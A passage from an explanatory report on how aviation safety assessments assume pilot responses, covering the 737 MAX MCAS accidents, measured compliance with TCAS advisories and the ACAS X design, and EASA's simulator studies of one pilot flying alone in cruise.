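However, they had disconnected the motor while the aircraft was still badly out of trim, so both pilots had to keep pulling on their columns. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and over the next two and a half minutes the airspeed rose from about 305 knots to beyond the 340-knot limit. Higher speed makes the manual trim wheel harder to turn. The Ethiopian investigators concluded that turning it would have taken too much force and too much time, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*.

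The recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim switches about 32 seconds before impact, so the crew had apparently reconnected the motor. The inputs moved the stabiliser only from 2.1 to 2.3 units. Five seconds later MCAS activated for the last time and moved it to 1.0, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

### Would better-trained crews have coped?

The Ethiopian investigators named MCAS as the only probable cause. The NTSB, which took part because the aircraft was built in the United States, objected in December 2022. It agreed that MCAS had started the accident, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. In its view, inadequate use of the electric trim and poor control of thrust were also causes, and the airline had failed to prepare its pilots for the situation described in the bulletin. France's BEA agreed that the crew's actions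 had contributed. It added that the pilots should have carried out the stall and unreliable-airspeed procedures before MCAS activated, and that the captain should not have kept trying to engage the autopilot.

These criticisms are specific and mostly persuasive. A crew that reduced thrust, trimmed fully after each activation and only then used the cutout switches would probably have survived. KNKT also attributed the Lion Air crew's difficulties partly to weak manual flying, checklist use and communication, and noted the same weaknesses in their training.

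Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, gave Congress the best-known reply. He said that "the startle factor is real and it is huge", and that it interferes with a pilot's ability to analyse a crisis and act. In its bulletin, Boeing had listed the possible warnings but had not told pilots that many might come at once.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review raised a different problem. Boeing had assumed that MAX pilots would be experienced on the previous 737, but some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and some new pilots went straight to it. The first officer of flight 302 had 361 total flight hours. Better training might have helped that pilot, but an authority cannot approve an aircraft on the basis of training its crews will not have had.

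The flights also provide a rough check on the assumption. Three airline crews are known to have faced the failure, and two of them crashed. If the three were a random sample, the true share of crews who would lose the aircraft would be above 13%, at 95% confidence. They were not quite a random sample, since two of the crews flew the same aircraft for the same airline and the third had read the bulletin. But the assumption would fail even if 13% were far too high, because when a failure occurs as often as the major limit permits, only about 1 crew in 10,000 can be allowed to lose the aircraft.

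The NTSB's two positions are compatible, because a crew can make mistakes that better pilots would have avoided and the manufacturer can still be wrong to have assumed that crews would not make them. In its 2019 report, the NTSB found that the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from each other and from what Boeing had assumed, and that Boeing had not considered how the combination of alerts would affect the pilots. The report did not analyse the pilots' actions.

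### What changed

The most important change was to MCAS itself. According to Boeing, it now activates only if both sensors agree and acts only once in response to a wrong reading, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. A crew that reacts slowly should therefore face one limited movement instead of a series. This protects passengers much better than a more accurate estimate of reaction time would have.

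Training changed too. In January 2019 Boeing proposed that pilots learn about MCAS from written material alone, but the FAA required simulator training when it allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. Two months earlier, airline crews with varying levels of experience had tried the proposed training in a simulator in London for a joint board of American, Canadian, Brazilian and European regulators. These trials gave the regulators evidence from ordinary pilots, though mainly about the training.

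Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can operate a safety-critical function or alter the flight path without a command from the crew, as MCAS could. It also ordered an expert review of the assumptions that the FAA and manufacturers make about pilot response, and required the FAA to ensure that operational evaluations of new aircraft include airline pilots with different levels of experience.

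Another provision barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying airliners without a modern alerting system that helps pilots prioritize problems. Two versions of the MAX were still awaiting approval when the deadline arrived, and Congress exempted them. In return, it required an additional check on angle of attack and a way to silence a false stick shaker warning on both new and existing MAX aircraft.

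The seven recommendations in the NTSB's 2019 report, numbered A-19-10 to A-19-16, went further than the MAX:

- **A-19-10 to A-19-12** asked the FAA to make Boeing, and then the manufacturers of other US airliners, recheck safety assessments that assumed an immediate and correct response to uncommanded control inputs. The recheck should cover every alert the crew might see. The FAA was also to notify foreign authorities.
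- **A-19-13 and A-19-14** asked for validated methods of testing assumptions about pilot response, and then for rules and guidance that require manufacturers to use them.
- **A-19-15 and A-19-16** asked for standards for systems that show pilots which action matters most when several alerts appear together, and then for a requirement to install such systems. The NTSB pointed out that the crew of Air France flight 447 had faced a similar confusion of messages.

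The Joint Authorities Technical Review wanted the FAA to replace the four seconds with times based on scientific studies that allow for surprise and the conditions of ordinary flights. Manufacturers would have to justify a time for each failure, and test pilots would wait that long before recovering. It also recommended that the FAA examine every major hazard for which the crew is a key protection, to see whether it could be catastrophic.

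These proposals would require considerable work, because manufacturers would need evidence of how crews respond to many failures for which they now simply assume a response. The FAA's 2024 guidance on system safety only partly meets them, because it kept the "reasonable expectation" standard.

In a draft review of the original certification after the Lion Air crash, the FAA found gaps in what Boeing had told it about MCAS but no failure to comply with its regulations, which shows why changing the rules mattered.

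## Collision avoidance, where pilot response is modelled and measured

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is about to come too close. Its designers specified the pilot response they expected, and researchers have since used radar data to measure how often pilots respond that way. No study supported Boeing's four-second assumption, and nobody knew how often airline crews would meet it.

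### How TCAS issues an advisory

TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. It uses the replies to track each aircraft's distance and height and to estimate how many seconds remain until that aircraft is closest. If another aircraft might become a threat, TCAS first gives a traffic advisory, which warns the pilots but does not tell them to manoeuvre. If the remaining time then falls below a threshold and the heights are also too close, it issues a resolution advisory. A voice gives the instruction, and a display shows which vertical speeds to fly or avoid. The threshold ranges from 15 seconds near the ground to 35 seconds at higher levels, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic management.

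A climb or descend advisory normally calls for 1,500 feet per minute. The most common first advisory in Europe is "level off", usually because an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards an altitude just above or below another aircraft. TCAS reassesses the situation every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the advisory.

If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew climbs and the other descends. Large airliners worldwide have had to carry such a system since January 2003, as Kuchar recounts in an overview from the Lincoln Laboratory, the American research centre that helped develop TCAS.

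### The standard pilot

The designers had to assume how quickly and how firmly a pilot would respond. The standard model has these values, where g is the acceleration due to gravity:

| Advisory | Delay before the pilot acts | Vertical acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| First advisory requiring a change | 5 seconds | 0.25 g |
| Changed advisory | 2.5 seconds | 0.25 g |
| Reversed or increased climb or descent | 2.5 seconds | 0.35 g |

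At 0.25 g, vertical speed changes by about 480 feet per minute every second. A pilot in level flight who receives a "climb" advisory therefore reaches 1,500 feet per minute after about 8.1 seconds, including the 5-second delay before responding.

Suppose two aircraft are at the same height, 25 seconds from their closest approach, and TCAS tells the first to climb and the second to descend. If the first crew responds exactly as the model assumes, the vertical distance between them depends on the second crew:

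| What the second crew does | Vertical distance at closest approach |
|---|---|
| Responds as the model assumes | About 920 feet |
| Starts 10 seconds later than that | About 670 feet |
| Starts on time but descends at only 500 feet per minute | About 620 feet |
| Does nothing | About 460 feet |
| Climbs at the same rate as the first aircraft | 0 feet |

This calculation leaves out later advisories, but it shows why flying opposite to the advisory is the worst response. A crew that goes the wrong way loses its own half of the manoeuvre, as it would by doing nothing, and also cancels the other crew's half.

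### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying a group of schoolchildren and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the 757's crew to descend. The 757's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew kept following the controller. Both aircraft descended and collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

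TCAS had worked on both aircraft. The German investigators found that the international rules on using it were incomplete and partly contradictory. A EUROCONTROL (2002) bulletin published that month describes the same conflict of instructions in another encounter. A controller told a Boeing 737 to descend when it was less than 5 nautical miles from an oncoming ATR 72, and TCAS then gave the ATR 72 a "descend" advisory.

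The rules are now clearer. The International Civil Aviation Organization's guidance says that pilots must avoid manoeuvring against an advisory, and its procedures bar controllers from trying to change the flight path of an aircraft whose pilot has reported one, according to a letter from ICAO (2022). Version 7.1, the current version of TCAS, is also better than earlier versions at reversing an advisory when one crew isn't cooperating. Its "level off" instruction replaces "adjust vertical speed", to which some pilots had responded by manoeuvring in the wrong direction.

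### The risk ratio

The usual measure of benefit is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = risk of collision with the system ÷ risk of collision without it

A ratio of 0% means that the system removes all the risk, and 100% means that it makes no difference. The numerator includes both collisions that TCAS fails to prevent and collisions it causes between aircraft that would otherwise have missed each other.

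Mid-air collisions are too rare for researchers to measure collision risk directly, so they simulate encounters. For EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), they started with over 12 million flight hours of European radar data. Where TCAS had issued an advisory, they removed the advisory's effect from the recorded flight path. They then built a statistical model that generates realistic close encounters, and simulated as many as would occur in about 30 billion flight hours.

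When pilots in the simulations followed the standard model, TCAS version 7.1 had a risk ratio of 4.9%, a twentyfold reduction in risk. This figure covers only the system's decision logic, not errors in tracking the other aircraft.

The international standard, Annex 10 to the Chicago Convention, sets maximum risk ratios that differ according to what the other aircraft does:

- 4% if the other aircraft has the system and its crew responds
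- 18% if the other aircraft does not have the system
- 32% if the other aircraft has the system but its crew does not respond

An equipped aircraft with an unresponsive crew is allowed to be more dangerous than an unequipped one, probably because of coordination, which commits the responding aircraft to a direction on the assumption that the other will go the opposite way. If neither crew responds, the ratio is 100%, because the system has had no effect.

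### What pilots do in practice

When TCAS issues a resolution advisory, the aircraft's transponder can report it to radar stations on the ground, so researchers can compare the instruction with how the aircraft moved. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, did this with 12 months of data from the busiest European airspace, covering over 9 million flight hours. In that data, 1,176 first advisories lasted long enough to analyse.

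Two methods of scoring the responses gave very different results. The first compared the aircraft's vertical speed 8 seconds after the advisory with the speed the advisory called for. It counted 38% of crews as having followed the advisory and 34% as having done the opposite. The second allowed for the standard delay and acceleration, and checked whether the pilot had changed the vertical speed in the right direction. It counted 55% as having followed the advisory and 1% as having done the opposite.

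The second method is fairer because the first could count a correct response as an opposite one. Aircraft were climbing or descending at over 2,100 feet per minute on average when TCAS instructed them to level off. After 8 seconds, a pilot who followed the standard response exactly would have reduced that rate by only about 1,400 feet per minute, so the aircraft would still have been climbing or descending at roughly 700 feet per minute.

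Here are the results of the second method at 8 seconds, with the two kinds of level-off advisory combined:

| Advisory | Number | Followed | Too weak | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 30% | 41% | 24% | 3% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% | 4% |
| Level off | 624 | 65% | 28% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| All | 894 | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% | 4% |

Crews did worst when the advisory required them to leave level flight. TCAS issued climb or descend advisories to 38 aircraft in level flight, and after 8 seconds only 2 were following them properly, while 24 had not measurably responded. Radar data updated every 4 seconds can miss the start of a manoeuvre, so some of those 24 may just have been slow. But these crews were probably the most surprised, and the result is a reason for caution about relying on a quick response from pilots in cruise.

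The study did not investigate why crews failed to comply. Michalski and Drozdowski found poor compliance at high altitude as well as at low altitude, where a common explanation is that pilots can see the other aircraft and judge for themselves. They suggest that some pilots delay a level-off until they reach the altitude the controller has cleared them to. Airline crews followed 59% of advisories and business-jet crews 40%. Differences in training may explain the gap, but the study cannot show this.

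Earlier estimates of how often crews did not follow advisories varied even more, from 1% to 35%, according to SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey*. Those estimates predate a survey of pilots that covered the five years to 2017. The survey drew 3,800 responses from 90 countries, but pilots chose whether to take part. American radar data gave compliance rates of 41% for climb advisories and 59% for descend advisories.

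Better responses went with larger vertical gaps between aircraft. Among close encounters with a single climb or descend advisory, the final vertical distance averaged about 460 feet in the 7 where the crew followed the advisory and about 280 feet in the 26 where the crew did not respond. In the two where the crew moved the opposite way, the distances were 129 and 69 feet. The sample is small, and the encounters may have differed in other ways.

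### What imperfect compliance does to the benefit

The 4.9% figure assumes that pilots respond as the standard model says, and nearly half of them don't. The limits in Annex 10 allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. If both aircraft have TCAS and each crew has the same probability *p* of not responding, independently of the other, then:

risk ratio = (1 − *p*)² × 4% + 2*p*(1 − *p*) × 32% + *p*² × 100%

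If only the crews that did nothing or went the wrong way count as not responding, *p* is about 10% and the risk ratio is also about 10%. If weak responses count too, *p* is 41% and the ratio is about 34%. The true ratio should lie between these, since a weak response is better than none. The estimate treats opposite responses as no response, which understates the risk, and uses the standard's limits rather than TCAS's measured performance.

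Even so, pilots' behaviour could make the remaining risk several times larger than the headline figure. EUROCONTROL calls pilot response the single most important factor in how well TCAS performs. A safety assessment that assumed that the crew had acted as required would not account for this effect.

### Letting the autopilot respond

One solution is to have the autopilot fly the advisory. Airbus offers a function that does this when the autopilot is on. When the autopilot is off, the flight director shows the pilot the pitch needed to comply. The pilots still watch the manoeuvre and can take over.

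A second Airbus function reduces the number of advisories by slowing an aircraft's climb or descent as it nears its selected altitude with traffic close by. High vertical speed is a common cause of advisories. Over half of Europe's level-off advisories went to aircraft climbing or descending faster than 2,000 feet per minute.

The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research partnership, studied the effect of extending automatic responses to every type of aircraft that carries TCAS, because pilots' responses often do not exactly match those TCAS was designed for.

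Having the autopilot follow TCAS advisories removes a human check, but that check provides little protection against false advisories, because pilots can't tell them from real ones in the seconds available. In rare cases a faulty unit has tracked its own aircraft as an intruder and issued an advisory to avoid it. EUROCONTROL says pilots should not try to judge whether an advisory is necessary, and should follow it unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. If the right response is nearly always to comply immediately, an autopilot is well suited to it.

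The pilots still have the important task of noticing if the autopilot hasn't responded. To do this they must know which mode it is in, and the Asiana crash showed how easily trained pilots can get this wrong. With drones, the concern is instead that the remote pilot may be slow or out of contact, so designers plan to use systems that start the manoeuvre automatically if the pilot does not.

### Designing for pilots who may not respond

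The other solution is to choose advisories that still work if the pilot responds badly. TCAS follows a large set of rules that engineers wrote and adjusted by hand over many years, which makes it hard to revise. Kochenderfer (2011) describes an alternative, in which engineers model the problem and a computer derives the best logic. This became the basis of ACAS X, a family of successors to TCAS. In outline, it works like this:

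1. Engineers describe an encounter with a few quantities, such as the difference in height, the vertical speeds, the seconds left and the current advisory.
2. They assign probabilities to what could happen in the next second. The other aircraft might turn or level off, and the pilot might or might not start to respond.
3. They assign costs. A collision costs a great deal, an advisory costs a little, and reversing an advisory costs somewhat more.
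4. Starting from the moment of closest approach, the computer works backwards and finds the action with the lowest expected cost in each situation.
5. The results go into a table, which the equipment on the aircraft consults during flight.

The table is fixed before flight. The computer derives it from a model, not from examples like those used to train machine-learning traffic detection.

The pilot's response enters at the second step. Suppose a pilot who has not yet responded has a 1-in-6 chance of starting to do so in each second. The average delay is then five seconds, as in the standard model, but 40% of pilots have still not started after five seconds and 16% have not started after ten. A system designed for a fixed five-second delay could wait until the last moment when a pilot responding five seconds later would still avoid a collision. The spread of delays gives designers a reason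 to make the system act earlier in some cases or change its advice more readily.

Early versions of this work assumed a perfectly predictable pilot. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer point out that safety can suffer when pilots don't respond as assumed, and they extend the method to account for uncertain responses.

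In the European simulations, ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, reduced the risk ratio from 4.9% to between 3.7% and 4.2% when pilots followed their advisories. EUROCONTROL puts the safety gain over TCAS at 16% to 24%. The gain rose to about 47% when one pilot did not follow the advisory. ACAS Xa also issued about 60% fewer advisories, which might improve compliance if pilots find the remaining ones more credible.

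Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS did slightly better than ACAS Xa when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. ACAS Xa gave an advisory in only 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS. The extra encounters without an advisory were ones where the aircraft converged very slowly, and the missing advisories did not reduce safety in the simulations. A 2025 EU regulation lets airliners carry either system.

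The simulated pilots either followed the standard model or did nothing, whereas 31% of the real crews responded weakly. Londner and Moss, in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, criticise models in which pilots respond the same way in every encounter, because simulations using them may underestimate the risk. Their model lets the response depend on the encounter's geometry and on how the system alerts the crew. The European data support this, since crews in level flight complied much less often than crews who only had to level off.

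### Why this is hard to repeat elsewhere

Collision avoidance is unusually convenient to study. An advisory lasts 25 seconds on average, and researchers can state the correct response in feet per minute. The aircraft reports the advisory automatically, and radar records what the crew did. Advisories are common enough to count, at about one per 7,250 flight hours in busy European airspace, and they usually end safely. Because a close encounter can be described mostly by two flight paths, researchers can generate millions of realistic ones and test how much a slow or missing response raises the risk of collision.

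Almost none of these advantages applied to the loss of airspeed readings on Air France flight 447. The crew had to work out what was wrong before choosing a procedure, and their responses could go wrong in many ways that a single number would not capture. Nobody had a tested model of how such events unfold that could be used to simulate a million more. MCAS had no record in airline service until its first failures, which came too late for the original safety assessment.

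Some of this approach could still apply to other systems. Manufacturers could state the response they expect in measurable terms, as the standard pilot model does, and airlines could check it against flight recorder data if the event happens often enough. A narrow alert with one correct action, such as a warning to pull up from terrain, suits this approach better than a system that advises where to divert. A pilot who disagrees with diversion advice may be right, so the compliance rate would be a poor measure of safety.

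## EASA's study of leaving one pilot alone in cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have approached EASA about letting one pilot fly the cruise alone while the other sleeps. The agency commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. That test is stricter than the one in the flight-deck rule, which does not require a manufacturer to compare its crews with any others. In June 2025 the researchers concluded that nobody could yet show that the two arrangements are equally safe.

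### The proposal and the test

In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), an airliner carries two pilots, and both are at the controls except in cruise, when they can take turns resting. In the version the researchers tested, a pilot could be off duty for up to 150 minutes, including the time needed to wake up fully and hear a briefing. Single-pilot operations would remove the second pilot from the aircraft.

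Airline pilots already rest in flight. On long routes, airlines carry one or two extra pilots so that two are always on duty. In a two-pilot crew, one pilot may take "controlled rest", which lasts at most 45 minutes and should be followed by 20 minutes of recovery. The aim of eMCO is to reduce the number of pilots that long-haul flights need, according to *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025).

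Some small business jets are approved for a single pilot, including the Honda HA-420 if its autopilot is working. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) explain in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* that European rules require two pilots on large airliners partly because a crash would kill many more people. Before a large airliner could fly with one pilot throughout, its manufacturer would also have to satisfy the minimum-crew rule.

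eMCO must provide an equivalent level of safety, which means it must be at least as safe as current two-pilot operations, including their occasional controlled rest. Manufacturers may compensate for the absent pilot with better automation, a system that detects when the remaining pilot is incapacitated, or help from the ground.

### How the researchers made the comparison

The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) managed the study, and the German Aerospace Centre (DLR) ran the simulator experiments. The researchers listed 25 situations that can arise in cruise, from a routine radio call to a hijacking. For each, they described what two pilots do now and asked what would change if one were asleep. They drew on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a survey of pilots and two experiments.

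Leaving one pilot alone looked manageable in some situations. If another aircraft came too close, for example, the researchers assumed that the autopilot would fly the avoidance manoeuvre and the pilot would only have to monitor it. A sudden loss of cabin pressure was much harder to manage. At 35,000 feet a person stays usefully conscious for about 15 to 30 seconds without oxygen. The researchers could not say whether the resting pilot could wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask in what might be 15 seconds.

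This method is good at finding the undocumented jobs that a second pilot does. It does not produce an accident rate for either arrangement, so the study could have found them equivalent only by judging each situation separately.

### The A350 experiment

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the larger experiment. In September 2024, nine crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich, for a total of 18 runs. The captain always rested while the other pilot, usually a senior first officer, flew alone. The researchers chose this arrangement so that a captain could not make the decisions without involving anyone else.

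The study only simulated the captains' sleep. A researcher led them to a briefing room or the coffee bar and brought them back two or three minutes after the pilot flying pressed a call button. To represent sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, the study did not let them touch anything or help with decisions until 15 minutes after the call. They could look at the displays and listen to a briefing.

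In the medical scenario, on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, the cabin crew reported a dizzy passenger 10 minutes after the captain left. At 20 minutes the passenger was unconscious, at 30 minutes stable, and at 35 minutes so ill that a doctor on board wanted to land as soon as possible. Meanwhile Lisbon, the most obvious place to land, closed because of strong crosswinds. The procedure did not specify when to call the captain. Four pilots called after the first or second report, and five waited for the last one.

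The other scenario was a flight from Munich to San Francisco. One hydraulic system overheated after 10 minutes. The procedure clearly listed this as a reason to call the captain, and all nine pilots did. As the captain sat down, the second hydraulic system began losing fluid. The pilot flying had to deal with both failures alone, and the crew then had to find a runway long enough for an aircraft with weakened brakes and controls.

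#### Diversions decided alone

In 8 of the 18 runs, the pilot flying chose a diversion airport, or at least began preparing for one, before the captain was allowed to take part. The crew later changed four of those choices:

| Scenario | Crew | First choice of the pilot flying | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 3 | Seville | Seville |
| Medical | 4 | Seville | Seville |
| Medical | 5 | Lisbon, which had closed | Faro |
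| Medical | 8 | Gran Canaria | Gran Canaria |
| Hydraulic | 1 | Prestwick | Shannon |
| Hydraulic | 4 | Shannon | Shannon |
| Hydraulic | 9 | Keflavik | London |
| Hydraulic | 10 | Prestwick, where the runway was too short | London |

If only decisions made before the captain was back in the seat count, there were six, and crews changed two of them.

Crew 5 made the clearest mistake. The pilot flying had overlooked the notice that Lisbon was closed, and realised this only while explaining the decision to the captain. The change took a few minutes, but discovering the closure during the approach could have caused much more trouble.

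The other changes were less clearly improvements. In the hydraulic scenario, three crews left reverse thrust out of their landing calculations, although it was still working. This made every nearby runway look too short and left London, about an hour further away, as the only option, while the aircraft was displaying a red instruction to land as soon as possible. Niedermeier and Buch could not establish whether the crews had forgotten the reversers or deliberately left them out as a safety margin. If they had forgotten, neither pilot caught the error even though both were back together.

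Waiting for the captain also had drawbacks. After the hydraulic failure, the pilot flying in Crew 8 kept heading for Iceland so that the captain could join the decision, and the British airports fell further behind. A first officer may choose badly alone but may lose good options by waiting. Captains told the researchers that they would always want to be involved because they are responsible for the flight.

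#### The 15-minute rule

The captain broke the recovery rule in 5 of the 9 medical runs and 6 of the 9 hydraulic ones. Captains entered data into the flight computers, calculated landing distances or joined in the decision. Two took up the monitoring role within three minutes of the call. The researchers had decided in advance not to stop them.

Several pilots said that a fixed waiting time felt artificial. Some thought adrenaline would wake them sooner in a real emergency, and three wanted the returning pilot to judge when to start. Zon and Roelen doubt this would work, because people are poor at assessing their own sleep inertia and may overestimate how well they can perform.

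Breaking the rule did little harm in Munich because the captains were wide awake. In a real emergency, a captain who had just woken up would have the same urge to help and might make things worse. The 15-minute rule is an assumption about how pilots will behave, like the four seconds in Boeing's safety assessment for the 737 MAX. This time the researchers tested the assumption on pilots long before any aircraft depended on it, and it failed in 11 of 18 runs.

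#### Workload and awareness

After each run, the pilots rated their workload from 0 to 10. These are the median ratings of the pilots flying, first for the period alone or with the captain still recovering, and then for the period with the captain back on duty:

| Rating | Medical, alone | Medical, together | Hydraulic, alone | Hydraulic, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 6.8 |
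| Time pressure | 2.0 | 2.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

Individual ratings varied widely around the medians. While handling the hydraulic failures alone, two pilots rated the mental demand at 10 and two rated it at 0. The highest rating in the medical scenario came from a pilot whose crew chose an airport almost beneath them and had to descend steeply. That crew asked about the airport's medical facilities but never checked for a reply.

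The ratings for flying alone are probably too low, because many captains helped when they were supposed to be sitting still. The aircraft also made the task easier, because its warning system listed each step to take and the autopilot kept working after both hydraulic failures. Several pilots thought the same emergency would have been much harder in an older or less automated Airbus.

The pilots also rated their own awareness of the situation, and captains who had just returned gave themselves higher scores than the pilots who had been flying all along, with medians of 47 and 33 in the hydraulic scenario. Niedermeier and Buch take this as a sign that the captains caught up quickly, and most captains said that the aircraft's status pages made this easy. But pilots can't account for information they don't know they missed when they rate their own awareness. In the medical scenario, one returning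 captain's first choice was Lisbon, because that captain had not noticed the closure either.

#### Missing cross-checks

Nearly all the participants worried about having nobody to check their actions. One pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure and noticed only because this set off another alarm. A second pilot might have noticed without the alarm. But all nine pilots switched off the correct hydraulic pumps with nobody to confirm the choice, after carefully reading the checklist aloud to themselves.

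#### How much the experiment can show

Niedermeier and Buch describe their results as qualitative. Nine crews are too few for any statistical claim, and the aim was to find hazards, not to estimate how often they would occur. The captains had no real rest, and all the pilots knew that something would cut the rest period short. Niedermeier and Buch recommend that future studies include real rest, and some of the crews suggested less clear-cut scenarios.

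No crew flew the same scenarios with both pilots on duty from the start, and this lack of a comparison group is at least as serious for a test of equivalence. Some two-pilot crews would presumably also have overlooked the closure of Lisbon. Without knowing how many, nobody can say how much of the trouble came from flying alone.

### The sleep-inertia experiment

A second experiment, in an A320 simulator in Braunschweig, did include real sleep. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) report in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia" and Task 6* that they had planned for ten crews to visit twice, once to rest undisturbed and once to have their rest interrupted. After ten months of recruiting, they had five crews, who came once each. The researchers attribute this to the early hours, the location, the lack of payment and the political sensitivity of the subject.

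The captain flew and the first officer rested, the reverse of the roles in Munich. Crews arrived at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours of sleep. At 6:30 the first officer settled down in the cockpit seat, wearing a sleeping mask and electrodes to record sleep. Two crews completed a 150-minute segment and faced an engine fire 40 minutes after it ended. For the other three, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes, so the captain had to wake the first officer, and an engine caught fire three minutes later.

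The first officers did sleep. Those with a full segment slept for 99 minutes on average, and the two in the interrupted group whose recordings worked slept for 38. The table gives the average time from the fire warning to each step, in minutes:

| Step | Rested as planned (2 crews) | Woken early (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Fire button pushed | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| First extinguisher released | 1.0 | 1.2 |
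| Second extinguisher released | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Warning cleared | 2.3 | 6.1 |

Waking up a few minutes before the fire made no visible difference to the urgent steps. Clearing the warning took longer, largely because one crew needed 11 minutes, but that step is not urgent.

This null result is weak evidence that sleep inertia is harmless. One group had two crews and the other had three, so the study could have missed even a large effect. The two recorded first officers woke from light sleep in the morning, and sleep inertia tends to be worse after deep sleep or at night. It also affects accuracy more than speed, and Fischer and colleagues mainly measured speed. One of the three first officers who woke early did not feel fit to act at all, so the captain did both pilots' jobs and put the fire out. Earlier research cited by Zon and Roelen suggests that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes.

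The captains' condition may have been the greater concern. Four of the five reported high levels of fatigue while flying alone, and several believed they had briefly nodded off. They found the work easy but dull. One pointed out that in an emergency, a pilot who had been flying alone for a long time might be a bigger problem than one who had just woken up. Again, the researchers had no normal two-pilot flights for comparison, so they could not tell how much of the fatigue came from being alone and how much from having been up since before 3 a.m. The captains had also gone without the coffee and food they would normally use to stay alert.

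### The second pilot as a detector

If the only pilot at the controls faints or falls asleep, something must detect this and wake the other pilot. At present, the pilot in the next seat would notice. Zon and Roelen looked for data on how well pilots do this and found a 1971 simulator study of subtle incapacitation, in which a pilot gradually stops functioning properly without collapsing. Colleagues took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice, with an average of 90 seconds. Zon and Roelen concluded that an automatic detector for eMCO should perform about as well.

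Ninety seconds is a modest target, and it depends on one experiment from more than fifty years ago. Even so, the researchers found no equipment that met it:

- **Cameras and eye trackers** can measure blinking and eyelid closure, but may not work reliably in all lighting or with sunglasses.
- **Sensors for heart rate or brain activity** are intrusive, and pilots are unlikely to accept them. European data-protection law also restricts the use of such personal data.
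- **Software that looks for illogical inputs** has little to work with in cruise, when a healthy pilot may not touch anything for a long time.
- **A button that the pilot must press at intervals**, like the dead man's device on a train, can raise false alarms or distract the pilot.
- **Visits from the cabin crew** can reveal a pilot who has collapsed or dozed off, but subtle problems are easier to miss, and a cargo flight may have no cabin crew.

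With a visit every 15 minutes, a pilot's collapse at a random moment would go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as in the 1971 study.

A human colleague also notices a wider range of signs than any one of these devices. They can see sweating or a change of skin colour, hear a strange remark, and ask a question to make sure. A detector would therefore have to notice as wide a range of signs as a person does, and as quickly.

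How much this matters depends on how often pilots become incapacitated. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite a rate of 0.45 medical incapacitations per 10 million flight hours. But the project's survey suggests that milder problems are far more common. About 6,300 pilots responded, and 4,161 of them gave information about incapacitation or impairment. On average, they had noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, or about once in every 200 segments of two and a half hours.

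The survey figure may be too high, because the questionnaire didn't define subtle incapacitation and many respondents probably included ordinary tiredness. It could also be too low, since pilots could report only the cases they had noticed. Drowsiness is a minor problem when an alert colleague is also in the cockpit, but it is more serious when the drowsy pilot is the only person watching the aircraft.

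American accident records from 1980 to 1989 list 51 scheduled airline flights on which a pilot became incapacitated, and the other pilot landed safely every time. On charter and other on-demand flights there were 32 such cases and 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations. eMCO would keep a second pilot on board, so the risk should be well below that of a true single-pilot flight, provided that something wakes the second pilot in time.

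### Cross-checking and the limits of one pilot

Two pilots also check each other's work. When one selects a new altitude or shuts down a failed engine, the other confirms that it is the right altitude or engine. Zon and Roelen found that this check was missing in many situations with only one pilot. They think a computer could make some predictable checks of this kind, but not all of them. A lone pilot would have to make the rest, and someone who has misunderstood a situation is likely to misunderstand it again when checking.

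Having a second pilot at the controls does not guarantee safety. Air France flight 447 stalled with two copilots at the controls before the captain could return. A sleeping colleague can hardly help in an emergency that develops so quickly, so the relevant comparison is between having one pilot and having two in the first minute, and neither simulator experiment tested this.

Toilet breaks are a more basic obstacle. The pilot flying would have to stay strapped in for a whole segment, which lasts up to two and a half hours, but healthy pilots go on average a little more than two hours between toilet visits. If the pilot flying could not wait, the researchers would count that pilot as incapacitated while the other was still half asleep. Most participants in Braunschweig thought the segments should be shorter.

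### The conclusion of June 2025

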